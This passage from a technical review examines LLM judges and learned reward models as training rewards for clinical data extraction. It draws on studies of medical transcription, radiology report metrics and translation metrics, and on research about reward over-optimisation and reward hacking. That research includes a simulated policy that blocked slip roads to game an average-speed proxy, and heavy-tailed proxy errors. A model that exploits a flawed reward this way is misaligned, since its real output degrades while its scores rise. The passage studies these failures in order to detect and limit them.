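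Such an instruction may have little effect unless the judge has been trained to apply it. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a judge that is given a safety guideline along with each response. It was better than other models at telling which of two responses broke the guideline more seriously, and most of that gain came from training examples ordered by severity. The test examples came from the same procedure as the training examples, so the result doesn't show that the judge could apply an unfamiliar kind of guideline. The equivalent for extraction would be to train the judge on the same errors under different analyses, with labels that change with the analysis.

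### The information a judge needs

Even a well-trained judge cannot tell from the trial report and the extraction alone whether reading 12 as 13 is a harmful error. As the worked example showed, that also depends on the analysis, the other trials and the value of each outcome.

Suppose a judge sees everything except the other trials. The same error might cause 12 extra events per 100 patients in a review where the panel relies on this trial alone, and none in a review that pools it with the larger trial. The judge receives the same input in both cases, so it must give the same score, which is wrong for at least one of them. A larger model or more labels would not change this.

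At best, the judge can learn an average. If the trial appeared alone in 30% of reviews and the rest pooled it with the larger one, a judge trained to minimise squared error would predict an impact of 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 events. That is too low for reviews where the trial appears alone and too high for those that pool it. Labelling outputs after the result is known would not help unless the judge also received the other trials as input.

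Developers could put those trials in the prompt, but the same policy may have extracted their data. As training changes what the policy extracts from the other reports, the pooled result changes, so an error that was harmless when somebody labelled it can become harmful later.

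## Testing a judge before using it as a reward

Even a judge that receives the whole analysis may ignore it and score outputs by how closely they resemble the reference. Developers can check for this before training by having the judge score errors whose downstream impact they already know.

### Matched pairs of errors

Developers can build such a test for the clinical trial by planting errors in a verified extraction and rerunning the analysis to label each error as harmful or harmless. They then pair each harmful error with a harmless one that is equally close to the reference. For example, reading 12 treatment events as 13 and reading 12 as 11 form a pair, because rule-based metrics score both errors the same but only the first reverses the panel's decision. A judge gets this pair right if it gives the output with 13 the lower score.

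| Type of pair | Costly version | Harmless version | Pairs that similarity alone gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same field, same size of error | 12 read as 13 | 12 read as 11 | half, by guessing |
| Same output, different analysis | 12 read as 13, panel uses the risk ratio | 12 read as 13, panel uses the risk difference | half, by guessing |
| Harmless error looks worse | 12 read as 13 | drug's name badly misspelt | none |

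The second row tests whether the judge uses the description of the analysis, because only that description differs between the two versions. Developers should also include correct outputs with unusual wording to measure how often the judge wrongly rejects them.

*WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025) gives a real pair of the third type from automatic transcripts of medical conversations. A doctor asked a patient with shallow breathing about swollen lips and a closing throat, and the software transcribed the patient's "not throat" as "not so". Another patient, asked about nausea, said "been feeling fine", which became "it's sitting fine". Clinicians rated the first error significant and the second harmless. But the word error rate (the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the length of the correct text) was 12% for the first and 33% for the second. The dangerous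 transcript scored better on all 28 existing metrics in the study. The researchers chose this pair to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often metrics fail in this way.

### The clinical transcription study

The full study used 298 patient utterances, all with transcription errors, from 21 follow-up calls after cataract surgery and 21 mock consultations with a general practitioner. Two ophthalmologists compared each transcript with the correct text. They marked whether the error would change their understanding of the patient's condition and, if so, whether the clinical impact was minimal or significant.

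They agreed on 79% of utterances, with a kappa of 0.54. The formula for kappa is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two figures imply that chance alone would produce about 54% agreement, which is high because most errors had no impact. Most disagreements were between no impact and minimal impact. The clinicians then met to resolve their disagreements, and the labels they agreed on became the reference.

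Existing metrics ranked the errors poorly. Ellis and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 0 when two rankings are unrelated and 1 when they agree completely. Ignoring the sign, tau was 0.21 for word error rate and 0.23 for BERTScore, a similarity metric that compares embeddings. A small model that checks whether two texts imply each other scored highest, at 0.42. The correlations would probably have been higher if the sample had included perfect transcripts, which any metric can identify. But a reward also has to rank imperfect outputs, so these figures are more relevant here.

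The researchers then built a judge from Gemini 2.5 Pro by tuning its prompt and leaving the model itself unchanged. An automatic procedure tried a prompt on small batches of examples, and the model reviewed the mistakes and proposed new prompts. This used 218 examples for tuning, 30 for choosing among prompts and 50 for the final test. A cost matrix set the score for each answer during tuning:

| Clinicians' label | Judge answers "none" | "minimal" | "significant" |
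|---|---|---|---|
| No impact | 1.2 | 0.3 | −1.0 |
| Minimal impact | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Significant impact | −1.2 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

Suppose an error has probability p of being significant and otherwise has no impact. Under the matrix, answering "none" scores 1.2 − 2.4p on average, "minimal" scores 0.3 + 0.1p, and "significant" scores −1 + 2.5p. The best answer is therefore "none" when p is below 0.36, "significant" when it is above 0.54, and "minimal" in between. The matrix favors caution only slightly, since calling a significant error harmless loses 2.7 points compared with the right answer, while calling a harmless error significant loses 2.2. If a missed error did ten times as much damage as a false alarm in some application, developers would need a matrix that penalized missed errors more heavily.

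On the 50 test cases the judge matched the reference label in 45, or 90%, with a kappa of 0.816. The two clinicians' original labels matched it in 94% and 80% of cases. With so few cases, the true accuracy is uncertain. A standard 95% interval for a proportion p from n cases, the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.9, n = 50 and z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is (0.938 ± 0.092) / 1.077, or roughly 79% to 96%. Ellis and colleagues resampled their test cases instead and got 82% to 96%. The judge could therefore be about as good as either the better clinician or the worse one.

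### Results for each severity class

The overall accuracy also combines errors of very different importance. The study reports F1 for each class, and these scores imply the following counts:

| Clinicians' label | Test cases | Judge correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No impact | 31 | 29 | 95.1% |
| Minimal impact | 6 | 5 | 76.9% |
| Significant impact | 13 | 11 | 84.6% |

A judge that answered "none" every time would be right in 62% of cases and miss every significant error. A developer most needs to know how many significant errors the judge catches. It caught 11 of 13, with an interval from 58% to 96%. It also wrongly called 2 of the other 37 cases significant. If only 2% of outputs had a significant error, instead of the 26% in this test, about three-quarters of its "significant" labels would be wrong at the same rates.

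More test cases would narrow these intervals. If a judge got 450 of 500 right, the interval for its overall accuracy would be 87% to 92%. Planting errors in extraction data doesn't require an annotator, so it is practical to build a test with hundreds of errors that matter downstream.

A judge's accuracy may also depend on how good the outputs are. *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy* (2025) measures the accuracy of translation metrics separately at different levels of translation quality. Developers could test extraction judges the same way, because a policy's outputs should improve during training, and a judge that can rank poor extractions may be unable to rank good ones.

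The results apply to one model with one prompt. When the researchers gave the same prompt to other models and averaged five runs, kappa was 0.79 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.46 for GPT-5 and 0.14 for Llama 3.1 8B. The prompt had been tuned with Gemini, which probably gave it an advantage. A developer who swaps in a cheaper model to score millions of training outputs would have to repeat the test.

Ellis and colleagues did not use the judge as a reward. The errors in their test came from two commercial transcription systems that had not been trained against it. A policy trained against the judge might make different errors.

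### Significant and harmless changes in radiology reports

There are larger tests of the same ability in radiology. In *ReEvalMed*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) built 400 pairs of chest X-ray reports, each containing an original and a version rewritten by a language model. Half of the rewrites contain a clinically significant change and half a harmless one, and clinicians checked them. For instance, changing a 3 cm mass to 8 cm is significant, while changing a breathing tube's position from 1 cm to 0.9 cm above the point where the windpipe divides is harmless.

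A good metric should give low scores to reports with significant errors and high scores to those with harmless changes. On average, seven of the nine metrics scored the reports with significant errors higher. BERTScore gave them 97.3 out of 100, compared with 93.0 for reports with harmless changes, and BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, gave 78.5 and 41.9. GREEN, which uses a language model to find clinical errors, scored the reports with harmless changes higher, but by less than a point (74.8 compared with 74.3).

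These pairs were not matched for similarity, however. Li and colleagues kept most of the surrounding text in the pairs with significant errors and often removed it from the harmless pairs, so that a metric could not score well just by measuring how alike two reports looked. But this also meant that a metric could score well by treating high overlap as a sign of significant error, a rule that makes no clinical sense. In a later study with the same pairs, BLEU classified only 19% of each kind correctly at its best balanced threshold, so reversing its classifications would get 81% of each kind right. If the pairs were matched for similarity, neither BLEU nor its reverse would do better than guessing.

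Li and colleagues also tested whether scores fall as errors get worse, using four reports rewritten at five levels of severity. Every metric's average score rose from the level with minor factual errors to the level with one significant error. The minor errors often involved larger changes to the text, so this result also shows that these metrics respond mainly to how much text changed.

### How CRIMSON weights errors

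Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, designed a metric around severity. A language model lists the abnormal findings in the reference and in the generated report, and gives each a weight w according to guidelines written with radiologists:

- Urgent findings, such as a tension pneumothorax (a collapsed lung under pressure), have a weight of 1.
- Findings that change treatment but are not urgent, such as a nodule, have a weight of 0.5.
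- Findings that need no action but are worth recording have a weight of 0.25.
- Expected or benign findings have a weight of 0.

The weight can depend on the patient. Calcium in the aorta is benign in a 75-year-old but may need action in a 25-year-old.

If a finding appears in both reports, it earns credit of w · w / (w + E), where E is 0.5 for each significant error in its details, such as its size or side. The score is then

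(total credit − total weight of false findings) / total weight of the findings in the reference

A separate formula keeps negative scores above −1. A report that lists no abnormalities for an X-ray with significant ones scores 0, and one that lists significant abnormalities for a normal X-ray scores below 0. Suppose the reference contains a tension pneumothorax, a nodule and a benign change in the aorta, with a total weight of 1.5.

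| Error in the generated report | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Benign change left out | 1.5 / 1.5 | 1.00 |
| Nodule's size significantly wrong | (1 + 0.25) / 1.5 | 0.83 |
| Pneumothorax on the wrong side | (0.67 + 0.5) / 1.5 | 0.78 |
| Nodule left out | 1 / 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Pneumothorax left out | 0.5 / 1.5 | 0.33 |

Counting missing findings would give the first, fourth and fifth reports the same score. CRIMSON doesn't penalise the benign omission, and it penalises missing the pneumothorax twice as heavily as missing the nodule. But it also penalises putting the pneumothorax on the wrong side less than missing the nodule. Baharoon and colleagues justify this partial credit by arguing that a radiologist will check the report and that even a flawed description draws attention to the right problem. Extracted data may go straight into a calculation unchecked, where a wrong value can do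 more harm than a missing one, so developers of an extraction judge couldn't simply copy these weights.

The team compared the metric with six radiologists' counts of significant errors for 50 reference reports, each with four generated versions. Across the four versions, Kendall's tau was 0.61 to 0.71 for CRIMSON's score and 0.62 to 0.70 for GREEN's. Counting CRIMSON's errors without weights gave 0.72 to 0.74, and weighting them by severity raised this to 0.77 to 0.80. Weighting helped somewhat, though the intervals overlap. The radiologists' counts are themselves not a very reliable standard. Li and colleagues found that the average correlation between the six radiologists' counts ranged from 0.12 to 0.55 across the categories of significant error.

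CRIMSON ordered the reports correctly in all 30 comparisons in RadJudge, a set of difficult cases on which three radiologists agreed. GREEN, the next best metric, got 10 right. But the same team designed both CRIMSON and RadJudge, and several of the test's categories match CRIMSON's design principles, such as handling benign findings and giving partial credit. CRIMSON's scores also agreed with radiologists' preferences better than the other metrics' scores did on a separate set of 100 comparisons.

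### Judges that flag everything

CRIMSON's results were less impressive on another team's test. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the 400 ReEvalMed pairs to compare 11 metrics and 8 language models prompted as judges, measuring the share of significant errors each one flagged and the share of harmless changes it passed. CRIMSON scored 75.0% and 80.5%, at a threshold chosen on the same pairs to best balance the two.

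Most of the prompted models caught nearly all the significant errors but also flagged many harmless changes. The last column of the table multiplies the rate of flagging significant errors by the rate of passing harmless changes. This estimates how often a judge would do both on a pair, if its two verdicts were independent.

| Judge | Significant errors flagged | Harmless changes passed | Pairs separated correctly |
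|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 96.5% | 8.0% | 8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.5% | 42.5% | 42% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.0% | 57.5% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.5% | 84.0% | 77% |
| MedGemma-4B, after training | 75.5% | 80.0% | 60% |

A developer who tested Qwen3-8B only on serious errors would think it was an excellent judge. As a reward, though, it would act much like exact match, penalising nearly every difference from the reference while using far more compute. Replacing a rule with a judge helps only if the judge accepts harmless errors as well as catching serious ones.

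Lu and colleagues also tried splitting the task between two prompts, one to find the differences and another to grade each one. GPT-5.1 then passed 69.5% of harmless changes, up from 42.5%, and still flagged 95.0% of significant errors. But Claude Sonnet 4.5's pass rate on harmless changes fell from 84.0% to 51.0%. Which setup works better depends on the model, so developers have to test both.

Training helped small models more reliably. The researchers took 2,000 real reports and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a significant error and a harmless change for each. A clinician reviewed 400 of the resulting 4,000 pairs and approved 93%. The researchers then trained MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, first to imitate the correct labels and then to prefer each correct label to its opposite. Before training, the model flagged 49.0% of significant errors and passed 9.0% of harmless changes. The gains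 from training may be somewhat inflated, because Claude had studied the ReEvalMed test pairs to write the guidelines for the training data, although the researchers told it not to reuse those pairs.

Extraction developers could test a judge the same way, using planted errors. Researchers already use radiology metrics to train report generators, but the three studies here tested only how well metrics and judges recognise errors.

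### Specialised metrics and general judges

The success of a small trained judge fits with two experiments by Gehrmann comparing specialised metrics with much larger general models. In the first, a judge had to pick which of two closely rated translations people had rated higher. CometKiwi, a 2022 translation metric with 550 million parameters, competed with GPT-4o and the 32-billion-parameter Aya Expanse.

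| Translation | CometKiwi | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 68% | 61% | 69% |
| English to Chinese | 86% | 80% | 79% |
| German to English | 59% | 71% | 62% |
| Chinese to English | 59% | 77% | 76% |

The specialised metric matched or beat the larger models on translations out of English but did worse than them on translations into English, in one case by 18 points.

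In the second experiment, models judged whether the source article supports a summary, which is close to checking an extracted value against its document. The judgments of a model trained on human labels correlated with people's at 0.59, compared with 0.50 for the best prompted model. The trained model may have learned the annotators' habits as well as the task, and Gehrmann notes that other researchers have found prompted judges doing better in similar comparisons. For an extraction developer with a few thousand good labels, a small trained judge is at least worth testing against a large prompted one.

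Gehrmann also found that two reasoning models agreed with each other on 89% of the summaries, while human raters agreed on 73%. The models' correlation with the human labels was at most 0.50, so they must often have disagreed with the labels in the same way. Agreement between a judge and a second language model is therefore weak evidence that the judge is right.

### Translation metrics and downstream tasks

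All the tests so far rely on somebody's opinion of what matters. Translation researchers have also compared metrics directly with downstream results. In an early study, *Extrinsic Evaluation of Machine Translation Metrics* (2022), Moghe, Sherborne and colleagues translated requests and questions into English and gave the translations to a model that had to complete a task. They used only examples that the model handled correctly in the original English, so that most failures would come from the translation.

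One of the three tasks, dialogue state tracking, is a form of extraction in which a model fills in fields such as a location or booking time from a conversation. The other two were answering questions from a text and turning questions about flights into database queries. The researchers tested whether nine metrics could predict which translations would make each task fail, using a correlation that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The highest correlations were 0.26 for dialogue state tracking, 0.14 for question answering and 0.23 for database queries.

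COMET, a metric trained on human ratings, gave a high score of 0.51 to a translated flight request that had lost the airline's name. It gave −0.1 to a correct translation about flying from Miami to Cleveland. The errors that mattered also differed across the three tasks. Bad grammar often led to wrong answers in question answering but did little harm in the other two tasks, and dialogue tracking did not need the pleasantries that translations left out. Moghe and colleagues recommended that metrics label the type of error instead of giving one score, so that users could count the errors relevant to their task.

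These metrics are now old, but newer work finds a similar gap. In *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?*, Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae (2026) had four models translate short English texts about one person into Arabic, Russian and Romanian. Native speakers then counted the people in each translation. EuroLLM 22B scored highest in all three languages on a reference-free version of COMET, but readers of its translations counted correctly only 77% to 81% of the time. Gemma 3 12B scored slightly lower, but its readers were right 87% to 89% of the time. A common error was changing "she" to "he", which made one person look like two.

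In a second experiment, language models played a negotiation game in which some messages went through a translator. Across 75 games, the metric's score fell sharply when translators added phrases such as "here is the translation" (a correlation of −0.93), but these additions had almost no relation to failed moves (0.03). Translating "disarmament" as "armament" had little relation to the score (0.08) but a stronger one to failed moves (0.32). The 75 games were repeated runs of 15 combinations of language and translation model, so they provide weaker evidence on failed moves than 75 independent games would. Still, the metric has the same problem as the hypothetical reward model that penalised a misspelt drug name more than a wrong event count.

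### Letting the judge pick from many samples

Fixed test sets contain only the errors somebody thought to include. Developers can find others by sampling many outputs for each document, having the judge pick the best one, and inspecting the winners. Suppose 1% of outputs contain a serious error that the judge wrongly ranks above all other outputs. An inspector who checked one random output for each of 200 documents would find about two with the error. If the judge instead picks from 100 outputs per document, about 63% of documents will have at least one output with the error, so about 127 of the 200 winners will contain it.

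Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used this method on two versions of COMET. For each German or English sentence, they sampled 100 translations into the other language. They then scored each sample with the metric, using the other samples as references, and selected the one with the highest average score. One selected translation gave 1980 as the year a musician left a band, when the source had 1970, and another misspelt the Algerian president's name.

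The researchers checked the numbers in the winners by program and then by hand. They found real errors in 4.4% of numbers when BLEU picked the winner and 4.6% when chrF++, another overlap metric, did. The two versions of COMET led to errors in 7.2% and 16.6% of numbers, although COMET generally agrees better with human ratings.

They then made small changes to correct translations to see how far the score of the first version fell. For translations into German, replacing one digit in a number, such as changing 12 to 13, lowered the score by 0.011 on average. Replacing one letter in an ordinary noun lowered it by 0.180, about 16 times as much. The gap was almost as large when COMET compared the translations with human references instead of samples.

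COMET had done well on a simpler test the year before, usually scoring a correct translation above one with altered numbers. That test did not compare wrong numbers with other faults. When every sample has some flaw, a metric with a small penalty for wrong numbers will score a translation with a wrong number above one with clumsy wording. Matched pairs should therefore compare flawed outputs with each other, as well as with correct ones.

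Amrhein and Sennrich tried to fix the problem by retraining COMET with about 61,000 artificial errors in numbers and names. The translations it selected then had fewer such errors, but the metric still penalised a changed digit much less than a changed letter in a noun. Learned metrics have other weak points too. *MetricX-24* (2024), which describes a later translation metric from Google, lists missing content, duplication and fluent but unrelated text among the faults they cannot reliably detect. The equivalents in extraction would be blank fields, repeated list items and plausible values that belong to another document.

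Developers could take the output the judge scores highest in groups of 1, 10 and 100, then run the downstream analysis on each one to count the errors that change its results. The judge's own score would not work for this, because selection raises it whether or not the extractions improve. If errors that change the results become more common as the groups get larger, the judge is not ready to serve as a reward. A judge that passes this test could still fail in training, because the extraction model may learn to produce outputs that it would almost never have produced at the start.

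## How far a learned reward can be optimised before quality falls

Even a judge that does well in such tests can be over-optimised. Researchers have measured the point at which the gold reward starts to fall, using trained reward models and mostly chatbot tasks.

### Measuring the turning point

In 2022, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses to general instructions, always marking the higher-scoring response as better. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels, and optimised policies against these smaller models. They used the large model's score as the gold reward and did not optimise the policies against it.

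They optimised by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, which corresponds to a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward over the starting policy followed these curves:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

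Here α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation reduces it. Both values depend on the method. The researchers chose these formulas because they fitted the data and did not derive them from theory. But they chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it also predicted the later results up to n = 60,000.

The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1) and its height is β exp(α/β − 1).

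With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n gives:

| n | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

For reinforcement learning with α = 0.8 and β = 0.3, the gain peaks at 1.59 when d = 5.29, a KL divergence of 28. Gao and colleagues likewise found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to over-optimise it. A KL limit that works for one method is therefore a poor guide to the other.

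Both curves are fairly flat near the top. Whatever the values of α and β, stopping at half the peak's KL divergence gives 91% of the best gain for best-of-n and 95% for reinforcement learning. Stopping at twice the peak's KL divergence gives 83% and 92%, so a developer who is unsure where the peak lies loses less by stopping early than by stopping late.

These curves are averages, and individual questions follow them less closely. When the question was what is full of holes but still holds water, the proxy selected "A sponge" from 10 samples, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From 100 samples, it selected an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The gold model also made a mistake, scoring an answer about a pothole at 0.55, higher than the sponge.

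### Larger proxies, more data and KL penalties

Larger proxies could be optimised further before quality fell. In reinforcement learning, α was about the same for every proxy, while β was lower for larger ones. In the example above, lowering β from 0.3 to 0.25 would raise the peak gain from 1.59 to 2.26.

More data also helped, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693, and training on 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686. Repeating the same data made almost no difference. Training on the same 2,000 four times gave 0.684, while 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

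Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy did not over-optimise sooner. It gained less from training because it started from a higher score.

Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It limited how far the policy moved from the initial policy, but at a given KL divergence, policies trained with and without the penalty had about the same gold reward. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

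The experiment leaves out labelling errors. The gold model produced the labels, so they were right by definition, whereas people who label extractions can overlook a wrong event count.

### How the possible gain depends on data

Gao and colleagues did not find a simple formula for the effect of data. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues at MIT proposed one. In their model, each possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the average gain over the starting policy is at most

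σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The first of the proof's two limits comes from the KL budget. By a standard inequality, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons contain no information about other responses, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. At best, a policy can choose the highest of about 2pM draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, which has an expected value of at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)).

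Aouad and colleagues also show how to get close to this limit. They rank about √(2M) responses by comparing every pair, which takes at most M comparisons. For each prompt, the policy draws up to e^K of the relevant responses and picks the highest-ranked one. When both budgets are large, the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit. With noisy labels, the method ranks responses by the share of comparisons they win, and the gain grows at the same rate.

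To test the formula, the team used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The data came from 1,000 chatbot prompts with 300 pairs of responses each, and M ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. A curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation (R²) in these maximum rewards, and about 95% to 96% when the proxies were trained on noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the gold model's ranking.

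This is strong evidence that the gain grows very slowly with data, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, R² was 99.2% for √(log M) and 99.0% for log M, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. The team did not train any policies, but imitated reinforcement learning by reweighting existing samples by their proxy scores, which gave similar results.

If the gain is proportional to √(log M), going from 10,000 to 1,000,000 comparisons multiplies it by

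√(log 1,000,000 / log 10,000) = √(13.8 / 9.2) = √1.5 ≈ 1.22

so a hundred times as much data buys about 22% more gain. This extends the formula beyond the largest dataset in the experiment. It also ignores p. If only 1% of responses were relevant to a typical prompt, the increase would be about 37%, because the smaller dataset would have been much less adequate to begin with.

The formula also suggests a KL budget not much above log(pM), because a larger one allows over-optimisation without increasing the possible gain. If we ignore p again, log(pM) is about 9.2 for 10,000 comparisons and about 13.8 for a million.

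### When few comparisons involve a costly error

Neither team studied rare, serious errors, but their results suggest that a model trained on a learned reward may improve less on errors that appear in few comparisons. Suppose a developer has 10,000 comparisons of extracted data, and the two outputs differ by a serious error in 2% of them. Only those 200 comparisons give direct information about serious errors. If the MIT formula applied to those 200 separately, the possible gain on serious errors would be √(log 200 / log 10,000), or 76%, of what 10,000 such comparisons would allow.

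That sounds tolerable, but 200 is far below the 2,000 comparisons at which Gao and colleagues' proxies began to do better than guessing. Reaching 2,000 would take 100,000 comparisons chosen at random, or 10,000 if the developer selected pairs so that 20% involved a costly error. (A proxy might learn something about costly errors from the other comparisons, and newer models may need fewer examples.)

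The KL budget would also be too high for costly errors, because the full dataset supports a KL divergence of about 9.2 but the 200 comparisons support only about 5.3. Between those two values, average quality could keep rising as the policy gets better at spelling and formatting, while costly errors stay as common or increase. A developer who watched only the average would continue training.

### Why almost any proxy can fail

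The scaling laws describe average behaviour in particular experiments. Theoretical work addresses which proxies are safe to optimise at all. The theorem by Skalse and colleagues, described earlier, shows that a useful proxy is safe only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does.

The reason is that policies can be mixed. Suppose the proxy is the share of ten fields that match the reference, and the true reward is 1 if the panel's decision is right and 0 if it is wrong. A policy that always misspells the drug's name but makes no other error has a proxy score of 0.9 and a true reward of 1. A second policy gives a perfect output 95% of the time and a completely wrong one, which reverses the decision, 5% of the time. It has a higher proxy score, 0.95, but a lower true reward, also 0.95. Whenever two rewards place some policy at different points on the scale from the worst policy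 to the best, they rank that policy and some mixture of the best and worst in opposite orders.

Restricting training to policies that already score near the top on the proxy doesn't remove the problem, because those policies can still be mixed with small amounts of others. One theorem says that useful unhackable proxies exist for a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem, which fails if the policies all lie on one straight line when plotted by how often they take each action. But reinforcement learning adjusts a language model's probabilities continuously, so a finite list describes it poorly.

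### Proxies that are right on ordinary outputs

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a less strict standard. It calls a score a proxy if the score correlates with the true reward over the outputs of a base policy, normally the model before reinforcement learning. Reward hacking occurs when training on the proxy leaves the true reward below the base policy's. In the paper's traffic simulation, average speed is a good proxy for short journeys when people drive normally. A policy trained to raise average speed blocked the slip roads, so cars on the motorway moved freely while others waited indefinitely.

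Let r be the correlation, and measure gains in standard deviations under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

where χ² is another measure of how far the policy has moved. It is the average of π(y)/π₀(y) − 1 over the trained policy's outputs, with π and π₀ the probabilities that the trained and base policies assign to output y. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1.5, the true gain is at least 0.33. If χ² is 4, the lower limit is −0.25, so the policy may have become worse than the base policy.

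A high correlation can hide a rare error. Suppose a judge measures general quality perfectly but ignores one costly error. The error appears at random in 1% of the base policy's outputs and costs as much as 5 standard deviations of general quality. The correlation between the judge's scores and the true reward is

1 / √(1 + 25 × 0.01 × 0.99) = 0.90

which most developers would consider excellent. But if training raised the share of outputs with the error from 1% to 50%, the true reward would fall by 5 × 0.49 = 2.45 while the judge's scores stayed the same.

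This change would have a KL divergence of only 1.6, well within the budgets above, but a χ² divergence of 24. KL divergence grows with the logarithm of how much more likely an output has become, whereas χ² grows with the ratio itself. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend penalising χ², which discourages outputs the base policy would rarely write.

### Errors with heavy tails

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that a KL limit can fail completely if the proxy occasionally overestimates by an enormous amount. They write the proxy score as true value plus error. If the error is heavy-tailed, the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential, for example in proportion to 1/t³.

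Suppose the probability of a score above t is 1/t³, so scores above 1,000 have a probability of one in a billion. A policy that produces such outputs one time in a thousand raises the average score by about 1, at a KL divergence of about 0.013. A policy that produces outputs scoring above a million one time in a million achieves the same gain at a KL divergence below 0.00003. The average score can therefore rise by any amount with almost no KL divergence and no improvement in true value. If the probability were e^(−t) instead, a gain of 1 by this method would require a KL divergence of about 1 at either threshold.

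Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores for 16,000 chatbot responses looked roughly normal. A search for token sequences with extreme scores also found little to exploit. Using the best sequence in 1% of outputs would take a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average score by less than 0.03.

Extraction scores between 0 and 1 cannot have heavy tails. But such a narrow scale may hide differences in harm. If every harmful error scores 0, training penalises an error that slightly changes a meta-analysis as much as one that ruins it.

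Kwa and colleagues also prove that if true value has no upper limit, and the error is light-tailed and independent of it, true value rises without limit as the KL penalty is relaxed. Gao and colleagues reach a consistent result for the case where true value and error are both normally distributed. Expected true value then rises with the proxy score at a constant rate, Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(error)).

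The gold reward did fall in their experiment, so the errors were probably not independent. Kwa and colleagues give an example of harmful dependence in which a judge scores very good and very bad outputs exactly but makes large random errors on mediocre ones. Its scores are right on average at every level of quality, yet under strong enough optimisation the highest scores go to mediocre outputs. An extraction judge might behave like this if it scored perfect and hopeless records accurately but made large random errors on records with only one wrong number.

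### How well KL limits work

Limiting how far the policy can move prevents the worst results, but the gains are modest. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a chatbot against a small reward model and measured the true reward with a larger one. The table gives the median of five runs for each method at its best penalty strength.

| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 16.37 |
| Proxy without a penalty | 9.16 |
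| Proxy with a KL penalty | 16.81 |
| Proxy with a χ² penalty | 16.94 |

The difference between the two penalties is small compared with the variation between runs (a standard deviation of 0.27 for KL), though χ² gave steadier results. The researchers also chose each penalty's strength using the true reward, which a developer wouldn't normally have.

The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. Wang and colleagues describe similar declines at high KL divergence in direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on people's choices.

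### Combining several reward models

Developers can also train several reward models and distrust any output on which the models disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of combining the scores of five models: taking the mean, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple λ of the variance from the mean.

Suppose four of five judges give 0.9 to an extraction with a wrong event count and the fifth gives it 0.1, and all five give 0.7 to a correct but clumsily worded extraction.

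| Score | Wrong count | Clumsy wording |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Lowest | 0.10 | 0.70 |

The mean ranks the wrong count higher, and the two pessimistic scores rank it lower. With a smaller λ, the second method would also rank the wrong count higher.

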